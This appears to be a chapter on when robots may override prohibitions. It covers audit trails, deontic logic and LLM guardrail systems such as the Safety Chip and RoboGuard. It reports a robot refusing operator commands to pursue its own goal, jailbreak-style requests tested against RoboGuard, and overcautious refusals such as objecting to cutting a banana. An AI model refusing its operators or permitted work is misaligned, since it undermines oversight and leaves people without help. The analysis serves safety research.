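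A design by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues leaves the decision to override a prohibition to a human operator. Their "ethical governor" is a program for armed military robots that checks attacks proposed by other software before the weapons can be used. It allows an attack only if no active prohibition forbids it and at least one active obligation requires it. If both conditions hold, it looks for a weapon and a release position that keep harm to civilians within limits. In one simulation, an armed drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural site.

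The governor never overrides a prohibition itself. Each rule has a plain-language description for a companion program, the responsibility advisor, which interacts with the human operator. Each rule also has a switch that can mark it inactive when an operator overrides it. Changing the rules that represent the laws of war requires special permission from two people. An inactive rule stays inactive for the current mission unless somebody switches it back on, so an operator who lifts a ban for one target also lifts it for the next. DIARC's override is narrower because it permits the action only once.

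Arkin's design works because not firing a weapon is usually safe. But if Rob does nothing, the patient stays in pain, and the operator can't be reached.

When a human is available, requiring two approvals greatly reduces the number of unjustified overrides. Suppose that a perfect search has left 100 cases, only one of which warrants an override, and that the robot's reasoner and a nurse must approve any override. If each is 95 percent accurate and their errors are independent, they will both wrongly approve only 0.25 percent of unwarranted overrides. The share of overrides that are justified rises from 16 percent with one approval to 78 percent with two. However, requiring both approvals also blocks almost 10 percent of warranted overrides. The benefit is smaller if the nurse sees only what the robot reports, because the nurse will tend to repeat the robot's mistakes.

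Some prohibitions could belong to a fixed core that nobody can override in the moment. The ban on killing a person is an obvious candidate. So is the ban on tampering with the execution trace, because a robot that could override it could hide all its other overrides. The ban on giving medication without permission is a weaker candidate. A hospital could lock away the opioids, require a nurse's approval for most other drugs, and write an exception for mild painkillers into the rule.

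The resident is the best person to decide whether the robot may enter the bathroom, and they can decide in advance. The robot could ask on an ordinary day whether it may come in if a visit lasts longer than 15 minutes and nobody answers a knock. If the resident agrees, going in breaks no rule. If they refuse, their refusal shows that the ban was meant to cover this case, and the robot has much less reason to override it.

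## After an override: records, remaining duties and people's judgments

Under the 2014 procedure, "administer the tablet" stays on the list of forbidden actions after Rob has administered the tablet. The moral reasoner approved one dose when the patient was in severe pain, had not yet taken anything, and nobody answered the calls. After that dose, it is no longer true that the patient has taken nothing. If the executive deleted the entry, Rob would be allowed to give a second tablet that the reasoner had not evaluated.

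Keeping the entry also lets software flag the dose as a violation when it compares the robot's actions with the list. Without the entry, the dose would look like any other permitted action. People treat broken promises similarly. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to take an injured stranger to hospital did the right thing, but still owes the friend an explanation.

### What a supervisor needs to check the decision

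Scheutz and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a robot that cannot prevent a violation has to be able to justify it, because people may blame the robot. The execution trace in the 2014 procedure records states, alternatives and proposed overrides, but a supervisor who wants to check Rob's decision, and not only learn that it happened, needs more. A full entry could look like this (the times and figures are invented):

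| Record | Rob's entry | What the supervisor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The norm | No medication without permission, in force when the treatment script started at 7:10 | Whether the ban applied |
| The facts Rob relied on | Patient reports pain of 9 out of 10; no answer at 7:02, 7:05 and 7:08; camera reads the label with 99.8 percent confidence | Whether Rob understood the situation |
| Alternatives tried | Patient declined a new position; planner checked all plans of up to ten steps and found none | Whether there was a permitted option |
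| Predicted harms | Without the tablet, three hours of pain; with it, a 0.5 percent risk of a reaction | Whether the estimates were reasonable |
| The verdict | Override, by 11 points to 12 | Whether the verdict follows from the estimates |
| The outcome | Tablet at 7:14; pain of 3 out of 10 at 7:45 | Whether the predictions came true |

Rob has to record the predicted harms before it acts. If the risk of a reaction is 0.5 percent, one patient in 200 will have one even if every override was the right decision. A supervisor who knows only the outcomes would probably condemn the override in that patient's case and approve the other 199. With the recorded predictions, the supervisor can judge all 200 by what Rob could have known at the time.

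The trace should also distinguish what the robot observed from what it inferred. For example, if the executive relies on the postconditions of "administer", the trace could include "the patient has swallowed the tablet" even if the patient hid the tablet under their tongue.

Another gap in the 2014 description is that it mentions only the overrides the moral reasoner proposes. From these, a supervisor can find tablets that Rob should not have given, but not patients whom Rob wrongly left in pain. For the supervisor to find both kinds of mistake, the robot has to record every consultation, including those in which the reasoner proposes no override.

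### Duties that begin with the violation

After giving the tablet, Rob should watch for a reaction and tell the supervisor as soon as the connection returns. The duty to report an unauthorised dose exists only because Rob broke the ban. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that takes effect when someone violates another. The list of forbidden actions cannot express this duty, so the robot in the medication script reports to the supervisor only because the programmer happened to put that step at the end.

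Contrary-to-duty obligations are hard to express in standard deontic logic. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a puzzle about a man who ought to go and help his neighbors but does not go. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.

Rob's case has the same structure. Let D stand for "Rob gives the drug without permission" and R for "Rob reports an unauthorised dose":

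1. O¬D (Rob ought not to give the drug without permission)
2. O(¬D → ¬R) (it ought to be that if Rob does not give it, Rob does not report that it did)
3. D → OR (if Rob gives it, Rob ought to report it)
4. D (Rob gives it)

All four statements seem true, and none seems to follow from the others. But lines 1 and 2 imply O¬R, a duty not to report, while lines 3 and 4 imply OR, a duty to report. Standard deontic logic does not allow both.

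Writing both conditionals in the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If line 3 becomes O(D → R), to match line 2, it already follows from line 1, because in standard deontic logic a ban on D implies O(D → anything), including O(D → Rob burns the house down). Line 3 also no longer gives Rob a duty to report after the dose. If line 2 instead becomes ¬D → O¬R, to match line 3, it is true just because Rob gave the drug, so it adds nothing to line 4.

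A common solution is to use conditional obligations, written O(R | D) and read as "given D, R is obligatory". Their meaning depends on a ranking of possible situations. From best to worst, Rob's could be:

- no dose and no report
- a dose and a report
- no dose and a false report
- a dose and no report

In the best situation overall, Rob doesn't give the drug, so Rob ought not to give it. Among the situations where Rob does give it, the better one includes a report, so if Rob gives the drug, Rob ought to report it. The two duties no longer contradict each other.

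The software still needs a rule for which facts count as given. If Rob may treat its own intention to give the drug as given, the ban never restrains it. The rule could instead count only what can no longer change, so that the duty to report starts once the patient has swallowed the tablet. This works for the report but not for precautions, because if Rob is going to give the drug, it should first check what else the patient has taken, while it can still decide against the dose. In Chisholm's original puzzle, too, the man should tell his neighbors before he sets out.

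Duties about how to carry out a forbidden action cause a further problem. James Forrester described it in 1984 with the example of a murderer who ought at least to murder gently. If Rob gives the drug, it ought to give the lowest effective dose. Rob does give the drug, so it ought to give that dose, which necessarily involves giving the drug. By the principle Scheutz and Malle used to derive a duty to harm, Rob therefore ought to give the drug, although the ban still forbids it.

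A robot's designer can avoid much of this by attaching the duties to the reasoner's verdict instead of to the violation. Each entry on the list could come with two short scripts, one to run after the reasoner recommends an override but before the robot acts, and one to run after it acts. For medication, the first script would check for earlier doses, cancel the override if the patient had already taken a tablet, and otherwise choose the lowest effective dose. The second would watch the patient and keep trying to reach the supervisor, even if the original script had ended.

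### A robot that answers questions about its choices

The supervisor who finally receives Rob's report will have questions. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes software that answers such questions from a robot's rules and actions. In its example, a robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one, but it is able to leave the shop with things it hasn't paid for.

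The robot has two rules, written in a temporal logic in which G means "always" and F means "eventually":

- ⟨o⟩. G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)): never leave the store holding an object o that you have not bought
- ⟨o⟩. F(leave ∧ holding(o)): leave the store holding every object o

The angle brackets tell the software to count violations object by object, so stealing two things is twice as bad as stealing one. Each rule also has a weight and a priority. The robot can trade off rules with the same priority according to their weights, but no amount of success with a lower-priority rule makes up for breaking a higher one. The method therefore combines weights with ranks. Here the rule against stealing has the higher priority, and the robot's options compare as follows:

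| Course of action | Objects stolen | Wanted objects missing |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one object and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy one and steal the other | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

Buying one object is best, and it does not matter which. The robot buys the glasses. When someone then asks why a statement is true of the robot's behavior, the software does the following:

1. It checks whether the statement is true. Asked why it did not buy anything, the robot answers that it bought the glasses.
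2. It checks whether the statement could have been false. Asked why it did not buy everything, the robot answers that this was impossible.
3. Otherwise, it constructs another course of action in which the statement is false, and compares the violations.

When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot answers that it could have avoided doing so without breaking a more important rule. If asked further, it describes the alternative of buying the watch instead. When asked why it did not leave with everything, it answers that this would have broken more important rules. It can then describe the theft this would have required and say that stealing the glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

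This robot explains why it obeyed a prohibition and let part of its task fail. The same method could explain an override if the duty to relieve pain had a higher priority than the ban on giving medication. Rob would say that it could have withheld the tablet, but that doing so would have broken a more important rule. If asked which rules it broke, it would name the ban.

Some of the method's assumptions would cause trouble at the bedside. Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the outcome of every action is certain, but the drug may cause a reaction, and Rob does not know how long the outage will last. They leave the problem of explaining bad outcomes that happen by chance to further research, though this is the explanation a supervisor would most want after a reaction to the drug. They also assume that the robot has already found the best course of action. The software does not check whether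 the alternative was better, so it cannot detect that an override was a mistake.

Finally, the software constructs the alternative when someone asks, rather than when the robot decides. This matters only if the robot lacked time to compare every alternative. Suppose Rob had thirty seconds to decide and did not consider calling a neighbor. An hour later, the software may correctly work out that calling would not have helped, but this played no part in Rob's decision. Only the trace can show which alternatives the robot considered before it acted.

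### Explaining and justifying

An explanation of an action gives the reasons or causes that led to it, while a justification gives reasons why it was right or at least acceptable. "The moral reasoner scored the violation at 11 and the pain at 12" explains why Rob gave the tablet. "You would have been in severe pain for three hours, and the risk was small" is an attempt to justify it. The hospital robot that left a fallen patient to deliver towels could accurately explain that delivering towels had the highest utility, but this would not justify leaving the patient.

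A good justification for an action can also be a false explanation of why the robot did it. Suppose a software fault makes Rob hand out the tablet, and another program then searches for a rule that supports what Rob did. It might find the duty to relieve pain and produce a convincing justification, although that duty played no part in the decision. The hospital would have no reason to look for the fault. To prevent this, the software should justify an override only with reasons recorded in the trace as ones the reasoner used.

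Malle and Scheutz's *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* lists justifications, excuses and apologies as responses to moral criticism. In one example, a woman named Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a store without paying. If she was homeless and needed a shirt, she has a reason for stealing it, which people may or may not accept as a justification. If she forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room, she has an excuse, because she did not mean to steal it.

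A robot that gives a forbidden drug because somebody mislabelled the packet has an excuse of this kind. The excuse does not apply to an override, because the executive found the action on the list and performed it anyway. The robot can still be wrong about other facts, such as how long the outage will last.

According to Malle and Scheutz, blame gives a person reasons not to break the norm again, and it can do the same for a robot only if the robot can learn from it. The 2014 procedure has no step that changes the moral reasoner's future verdicts when a supervisor criticises an override, so the criticism has to reach someone who can change the reasoner or the list.

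### Choosing the principle afterwards

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) presents software that explains why a plan is permissible or impermissible under deontology, utilitarianism or a do-no-harm principle. The software takes these principles from the tests for action plans that Lindner helped develop.

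The software separates sufficient reasons from necessary ones. Suppose Rob opened a medicine cabinet without authority and then gave the tablet, and the designer marked both actions as bad. Under deontology, either action is sufficient to make the plan impermissible. If Rob reported only the tablet, the supervisor might think that permission to give it would have made the plan permissible. The full reason is that Rob did both, and a permissible plan would have to avoid both.

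A user can also name a moral principle and ask why the robot chose one action instead of another. The software searches for a plan that contains the other action and satisfies the principle. If it finds none, it searches again without the principle and explains how the resulting plan violates it. In the example, a railway conductor in the trolley case asks why the system did not pull the lever. The software applies the "do no harm" principle and answers that pulling the lever would cause a death. The conductor then asks about utilitarianism, learns that it permits pulling the lever, and pulls it.

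This helps someone who is planning an action, but it is risky after an override. Many violations are permissible under some principle, so a robot that could choose its principle afterwards could nearly always justify itself. The supervisor needs to know which principle the moral reasoner applied at the time.

### Whether explanations help people understand

Kasenberg and colleagues tested their explanations on 89 people recruited online. Each read five dialogues with the shopping robot in one of three versions. The first used the software's full answers. The second had vague, human-written answers, for instance that the alternative would have broken more important rules. The third gave the same information as the first in clumsy language close to the logical formulas. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements about the robot.

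People who read the full answers agreed significantly more strongly than readers of each other version that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions. They also trusted the robot's ability to obey norms more than readers of the clumsy version did (p = 0.004). Their trust was not significantly higher than that of readers of the vague version (p = 0.060), although Kasenberg and colleagues write that the study confirmed their hypothesis about trust. Part of the gain over the clumsy version may come from better English.

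People can feel that they understand a robot without being able to predict its verdicts. Krarup and colleagues tested prediction with 245 people in six groups. Everyone read about the lever case and saw the robot's verdict with an explanation based on one of the three principles. Half the groups also read why the other option was permissible or not. Participants were then asked to predict the robot's verdict on pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, regardless of their own view.

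People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought it more likely that the robot would approve of pushing the man than those who had read either of the other explanations. The deontological and utilitarian robots had both permitted pulling the lever, so people in these groups could not have relied on the verdict alone and must have applied the reason to the new case. Discussing the other option as well made no statistically significant difference. The study used simple principles and a single new dilemma. A calculation with a dozen weights and probabilities would be much harder to follow.

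These results favor giving the supervisor reasons along with the verdict. A supervisor who can predict what the robot will do is also better able to disagree with it, for example after realising that the same reasoning would let Rob hand out a much stronger drug.

### Robots that disobey for the team

Experiments have tested how people react when a robot acts against their instructions. In *Disentangling the Effects of Robot Affect, Embodiment, and Autonomy* (Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2011), 101 people, mostly students, worked with a robot running DIARC and were asked to imagine they were exploring a distant planet. Each person directed the robot by voice around a room to find a place with a strong radio signal, while also solving multiplication problems that stood for measurements of rocks. Each of the three trials lasted three and a half minutes, and the team succeeded only if the robot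 transmitted the results in the last minute.

For about half the participants, the robot only obeyed commands. For the others, it also had its own goal of transmitting the data, and this goal rose in priority as the deadline approached. After about two minutes, the goal took priority over obeying commands, so the robot searched for the signal itself and refused commands to move, replying that it had to find the transmission point. The experiment also varied whether the robot was physically present or simulated on a screen, and whether its voice sounded increasingly stressed.

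| | Obedient robot | Robot that took over |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials out of 3 | 1.16 | 2.57 |
| Commands given over three trials | 94 | 64 |
| "The robot appeared to make its own decisions" (1 to 9) | 2.95 | 6.10 |
| "The robot appeared to disobey my commands" (1 to 9) | 3.53 | 4.93 |

People noticed the disobedience but did not rate the robot as significantly less cooperative for it. They found the robot that took over more annoying than the obedient one when it was in the room with them, but less annoying when it was on a screen. A trial in simulation could therefore make an override seem more welcome than it would be in a patient's bedroom.

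In his 2014 chapter, Scheutz cites the 2011 experiment and one from 2009 as evidence that people accept disobedience that serves the team's goal, as long as the robot justifies it. Schermerhorn and Scheutz summarise the 2009 study as finding that people accepted a robot that disobeyed orders if this improved the team's chances. But the 2011 experiment cannot show that justification led people to accept the refusals, because every robot that refused a command to move gave the same reason. People may have tolerated the refusals simply because the team did better. Testing this would require some robots to refuse without giving a reason, and some to give a reason and then fail.

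The robot also didn't break any prohibition that protects people. It disobeyed to reach a goal, which the experimenters had told participants was their highest priority. The worst possible outcome was a failed trial in a game. Rob's supervisor might care more about controlling who gets which drug than about Rob's goal.

### Blame for acting and for doing nothing

In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) had participants read about a runaway train in a mine. A human or a robot could let it kill four miners or divert it onto a track where it would kill one. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

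A hospital therefore can't assume that people will excuse a robot because it let its script fail instead of breaking a rule. The finding may not carry over to the bedside, since one unauthorized tablet is very different from a death, and people who read a story have no stake in the outcome. A designer also can't infer from the finding what the robot ought to do in the mine. People may expect robots to calculate coldly because they have seen such robots in films, which would not be a reason to build them that way.

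Malle and Phillips later compared explanations with justifications directly and found, as the title of their 2023 paper states, that only a robot's justifications reduce people's moral criticism and preserve their trust. If this holds for care robots, Rob should tell the patient and the supervisor why giving the tablet was worth the violation, not only how it came to do so.

But a justification can be persuasive even when the override was wrong. Suppose Rob gives a patient the wrong tablet and says it could not leave them in such pain. The patient, who feels better and has had no reaction, may well forgive the robot and trust it with the next dose. Judged by ratings of blame and trust, this override would be a success, although the robot misread the label. To find out whether its robots decide well, a hospital should have someone compare the trace with the packet, preferably before that person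 hears the robot's justification.

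## When a language model writes the script

In the 2014 procedure, the script exists before the robot starts. Many newer robots instead get their steps from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write text, or from a vision-language model, which also takes images as input. When someone asks for breakfast, the model writes a sequence of steps using the robot's available functions, such as "go to", "find" and "grab".

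Having a language model write the script affects the check for forbidden actions in three ways. First, a designer cannot draw up a suitable list for each sub-script, because nobody can inspect the steps in advance and the same request may produce different steps each time.

Second, the rules can be in ordinary language. A model can apply "nothing with dairy for this patient" to a latte even if no list mentions lattes. A search for a proof that a forbidden state follows might never end, while a model gives an answer within seconds, though that answer may be wrong.

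Third, the model that writes the plan may also judge whether it is permissible. If the model misclassifies a painkiller as a vitamin, it will both plan to hand out the tablet and approve the plan.

### The Safety Chip

The simplest way to give a model prohibitions is to write them into its instructions next to the task. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) compared this with using a separate monitor. The figures are out of date because the experiments used GPT-4, but the design clearly separates planning from checking.

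Before the robot starts, a designer writes the constraints in English. A language model translates each one into linear temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. The software then joins them into one formula and turns it into an automaton. While the robot works, the system repeats these steps:

1. The planning model proposes the next action.
2. The automaton checks whether the action breaks a constraint or makes it impossible to satisfy all of them later.
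3. If the action passes, the robot performs it.
4. If not, the software blocks the action, and a language model writes an explanation of which constraint it would break and why.
5. The software adds the explanation to the planner's instructions, and the planner proposes something else.

In one example, a robot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten deliberately arbitrary constraints. The planner first proposes walking to the bedside table, where the book is. The monitor blocks this because the robot must visit the bookshelf first, so the planner sends it there and then to the table. The monitor next blocks "grab book" until the robot has turned on the coffee machine. After the delivery, the monitor blocks the planner's attempt to stop, because delivering the book obliges the robot to put the mail on the office table.

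The Safety Chip looks for a permitted alternative, as Scheutz and Malle's executive does. The automaton determines whether an action is allowed and the language model only explains the result, so a bad explanation can waste time but cannot let a forbidden action through.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five constraints. One set of constraints concerned only the order in which the robot visited rooms, and the other also covered handling objects:

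| | Rooms: tasks completed | Rooms: constraints kept | Objects: tasks completed | Objects: constraints kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without constraints | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in the instructions, worded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked translations | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, translations checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

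The two scores of 100 percent are unsurprising, because the test counted a run as unsafe if it entered a state forbidden by the same automaton that was blocking the robot's actions. The completion rate of 98 percent is more informative. It shows that the planner nearly always found a permitted route, though Yang and colleagues had made sure that every task had one.

On a real four-legged robot with up to ten constraints, the Safety Chip again satisfied all of them. The planner that was given the constraints only in its instructions did much worse as their number grew, and it never satisfied them all when there were more than five.

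In three further tests, the constraints contradicted the task. The Safety Chip aborted each time without entering a forbidden state, while the other two planners tested tried to finish the task and broke the constraints. Yang and colleagues count aborting as the right response. Their system has no component for judging whether a task is important enough to justify a violation.

The monitor also checks only whether the robot could still satisfy the constraints logically, not whether it could do so physically. Suppose a robot must close the fridge after opening it. The monitor will let the robot open the fridge because closing it later would satisfy the constraint, even if by then the robot will be holding a tray with both hands. A classical planner with the same constraint would have to find the closing step before returning a plan.

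### RoboGuard

An expert cannot check formulas in advance if the robot derives them from surroundings it has only just seen. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe a system for this situation named RoboGuard. The designer supplies only general rules. In the main tests, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas. RoboGuard then works as follows:

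1. The robot builds a map of regions and objects as it moves.
2. A second language model receives the map, the rules and a list of the robot's functions. It does not see the user's request, so a user cannot talk it out of a rule.
3. This model applies each rule to the map and writes constraints such as G¬goto(region 1), "never go to region 1", with a reason for each.
4. Software turns the constraints into an automaton and runs the planner's whole proposed plan through it.
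5. If the plan complies, the algorithm returns it. If not, the algorithm returns only the constraints.

In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so the second model wrote no constraints and the robot explored. When the robot found someone, the model added a constraint against driving to that person, and RoboGuard blocked the rest of the plan.

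Ravichandran and colleagues describe RoboGuard's final step as following the proposed plan as closely as safety allows, but their published algorithm only accepts or rejects the whole plan. If one step of a ten-step search for a lost laptop leads through a room where somebody is getting dressed, the algorithm rejects all ten steps, even if there is another route. A robot can satisfy constraints of the form "never go there" by standing still, so RoboGuard refuses the plan rather than finding a substitute. The planner can still propose another plan, but the algorithm has no step that tells the planner why the first was rejected.

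The tests used seven kinds of harmful behavior, such as blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three simulated environments. Without RoboGuard, the planner carried out 1.3 percent of the plainly worded requests and 92.3 percent of those designed to get past its safety training. With RoboGuard, the rates fell to 0.2 and 2.3 percent. On a real wheeled robot, the rate for requests designed to get past the training fell from 100 percent to zero.

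RoboGuard did not stop the planner from completing any of the safe tasks. But these tasks, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, give a safety system little reason to intervene, so they do not show whether RoboGuard would let a robot drive up to someone who has fallen.

The remaining failures came from the second model, because the automaton enforces whatever constraints it receives. In some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In another comparison, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4.3 to 12.8 percent. The general rules let RoboGuard handle places the designer has never seen, but no person checks the resulting formulas the way experts did for the Safety Chip.

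Designers can make exceptions only by changing the rules. For a disaster-response robot, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule, because finding victims matters more, and told the robot to avoid hazardous areas and not to obstruct first responders. If a victim is in a hazardous area, the robot is still forbidden to enter, and the system has no component for weighing the victim's life against the rule.

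### Constitutions and amendments

Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied longer sets of rules in ordinary language, which they call robot constitutions. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues had models write most of these rules from pictures of possible accidents.

The process starts with a real photograph of a home or office. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it. The vision-language model then describes situations the robot might be in, writes good and bad instructions for each, and writes a rule against the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at any living being. To build a constitution, the software goes through thousands of these rules and adds each one only if it causes no ethical conflict and the constitution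 does not already cover it.

Sermanet and colleagues then amend the rules automatically. A language model invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, then amends the rule to cover it. It repeats this until it finds no more such situations or reaches a set number of rounds. In their example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so the robot might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amendment changes the absolute ban into a requirement to minimise harm.

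After the amendment, surgery is no longer forbidden, so the robot needs no override to perform it. People can review the exception before the robot uses it, as Sermanet and colleagues recommend. But "minimise harm" applies to every injury, not only to surgery. The 2014 procedure lets a robot weigh harms only after it has failed to find a permitted alternative, whereas the amended law calls for the robot to weigh them from the start. A narrower amendment that permitted surgery with the patient's consent would have kept more of the ban.

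When the model checks an instruction, it can also state whether the instruction violates the constitution, give a reason, cite the rule and propose a substitute, or "fix". In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the model proposes turning the stove off first. This keeps the original action and adds a step that makes it safe.

The check can also be too strict. In a live video demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items.

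### What the ASIMOV scores measure

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test questions, to compare constitutions. The questions come from the edited photographs, hospital injury reports, moral dilemmas and science fiction. Each question gives a model a situation and an instruction, and the model classifies the instruction as desirable or undesirable. Its score is the share of its answers that match people's judgments.

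Each constitution went through two versions of the test. In the second, the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly. This shows how much the written rules determine without the model's own judgment. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, include:

| Constitution | Normal test | Values swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
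| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two-line "good person" rule, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

A constitution of about 300,000 characters, the length of a short book, has the best average, 84.3 percent. In normal use, it beats having no constitution by only four points and does slightly worse than the two-line rule. Most of its advantage appears when the model's own values are unreliable. Amending rules by adding exceptions improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse on both tests.

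The scoring creates a problem for overrides because a model cannot answer that an action breaks a rule but is still right. A model with a constitution is asked only whether an instruction violates it, and every violation counts as undesirable. Suppose the constitution forbids entering a bathroom and the resident has collapsed inside. A model that correctly reports a violation is marked wrong if people think the robot should go in.

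Some of the benchmark's dilemmas are situations that a language model invented to show where a rule fails, so the right answer can be an action that the original rule forbids. The evaluation set contains 100 of these situations, and people have labelled only 35 of the 200 instructions in them.

According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google has since further trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models on questions from the ASIMOV data. If this training works through rewards and penalties, it is open to Baum and colleagues' objection that it reduces norms to penalties that rewards can outweigh.

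*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which covers more kinds of injury and adds generated videos and questions about physical constraints. It also showed that models' performance depends on whether they receive a situation as text or in another form. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, together with Gemini Robotics 2. The new version concerns how a robot's model coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty, which is closer to Rob's task at the bedside than answering a yes-or-no question. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google claims significant gains in following safety instructions and in a test of safety near people, but these are the company's own results.

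### Refusing a dangerous request and doing a task safely

A model that recognises a dangerous instruction in a test question may still carry it out when planning for a robot. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated household with 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. It compared nine ways of building a robot agent around GPT-4. None of the agents received safety instructions, so the results measure how cautious they were unprompted, not how well they obeyed a prohibition.

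In 300 of the hazardous tasks, the danger was explicit, as in "break the vase". The most cautious of the nine designs refused 10 percent of these tasks, and six refused almost none.

Another 50 tasks were long and had a safety requirement that the agent could meet while doing everything the user wanted. For example, it had to cook a potato and water a plant, but turn off the burner within two steps of turning it on. Three of the designs performed as follows:

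| Design | Refused explicit dangers | Long task done safely | Long task done unsafely | Long task not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10% | 4% | 8% | 88% |
| ProgPrompt | 7% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| KARMA | 0% | 70% | 11% | 19% |

ReAct refused most often but was the second worst of the nine at completing long tasks safely. KARMA, which has a separate memory, was the best at this and refused nothing. A benchmark that measured only refusals would have ranked ReAct above KARMA.

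An agent can also avoid harm because it plans badly. To estimate how often this happens, Yin and colleagues let θ be the share of safe tasks that an agent completes, and α the chance that it notices the danger in a hazardous task it has accepted and fails on purpose. If θ and α are independent and both kinds of task are equally hard, the agent completes θ(1 − α) of the hazardous tasks it accepts. The share it fails on purpose is the difference between the two completion rates, θα. For instance, if an agent completes 70 percent of safe tasks and 50 percent of the hazardous tasks it accepts, it fails 20 percent of those hazardous tasks on purpose and 30 percent through bad planning. In all nine designs, bad planning accounted for more failures than caution.

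Yin and colleagues also put a GPT-4 filter between the planner and the robot, in the same position as DIARC's check. It inspected each step and stopped the robot if the step seemed unsafe. The filter blocked some dangerous actions, but it also stopped many safe tasks and hardly helped with the long tasks. One likely reason is that the danger in the potato task comes from a missing step, turning off the burner. Every action in the plan can be harmless on its own, so the filter has nothing to block. The Safety Chip could handle this with a constraint that requires the missing step.

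The newest model in these tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), did much better than the others on the long tasks but only slightly better on the other hazardous ones. Planners that use 2026 models may score differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews two other benchmarks from 2025 with a similar pattern. In AGENTSAFE, even models that were good at recognising hazards refused almost no dangerous instructions. In IS-Bench, asking models to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

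IS-Bench rewards a robot for removing a danger and then continuing its task. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes an IS-Bench task in which a robot has to clean a kitchen sink that has an electric blender in it. The robot should move the blender to the counter before wiping the sink. *SPOC* (2026) likewise requires extra steps, such as closing the fridge after putting food in it. These benchmarks test something close to substitution, since the robot has to change the plan without giving up the goal.

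### Whether any benchmark rewards a justified override

The systems differ in how they respond to a forbidden step, but none of them has a procedure for an override:

| System | What judges a step | Response to a forbidden step | Override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | Automaton from constraints checked by experts | Explains the problem and asks for another action; aborts if the task contradicts the constraints | No |
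| RoboGuard | Automaton from constraints written by a second model | Rejects the whole plan | No |
| Robot constitution | Language model with written rules | Reports a violation and can suggest a fix | No, but amendments can add exceptions |

The benchmarks give designers little reason to add a moral override. In *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025), a plan is safe only if every action is safe in the state where the robot takes it and the final state contains no hazard. *GuardianBench* (2026) shows a model a household scene with an instruction and accepts only "Safe" or "Unsafe" as an answer.

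*BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tests software agents rather than robots, makes a finer distinction between justified refusals and "over-refusals", in which an agent turns down a legitimate and safe request. But it counts any action that violates a policy as unsafe, however good the reason. A robot that never overrides a prohibition could get full marks on all three, even if it left a patient to die because it was forbidden to use the adrenaline injector beside them.

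A benchmark for overrides could present one scene in several versions. Suppose a robot may not use the injector without a nurse's approval:

- The patient has a severe reaction and a nurse answers the call. The robot should ask for approval.
- Nobody answers, but a trained visitor is in the room. The robot should get the visitor to help.
- Nobody answers and nobody else is there, but the patient has only a mild rash. The robot should leave the injector alone and keep calling.
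- Nobody answers, nobody else is there, and the patient can hardly breathe. The robot should use the injector.

The benchmark would need a separate score for each version. If it had equal numbers of all four, a robot that never overrides could still score 75 percent. A robot that overrides whenever it finds no alternative could get the same total by failing only the third version, but its mistakes would be very different. People would also have to agree on the right answers, which is easy for these four versions but harder when a patient is in severe pain but not in danger.
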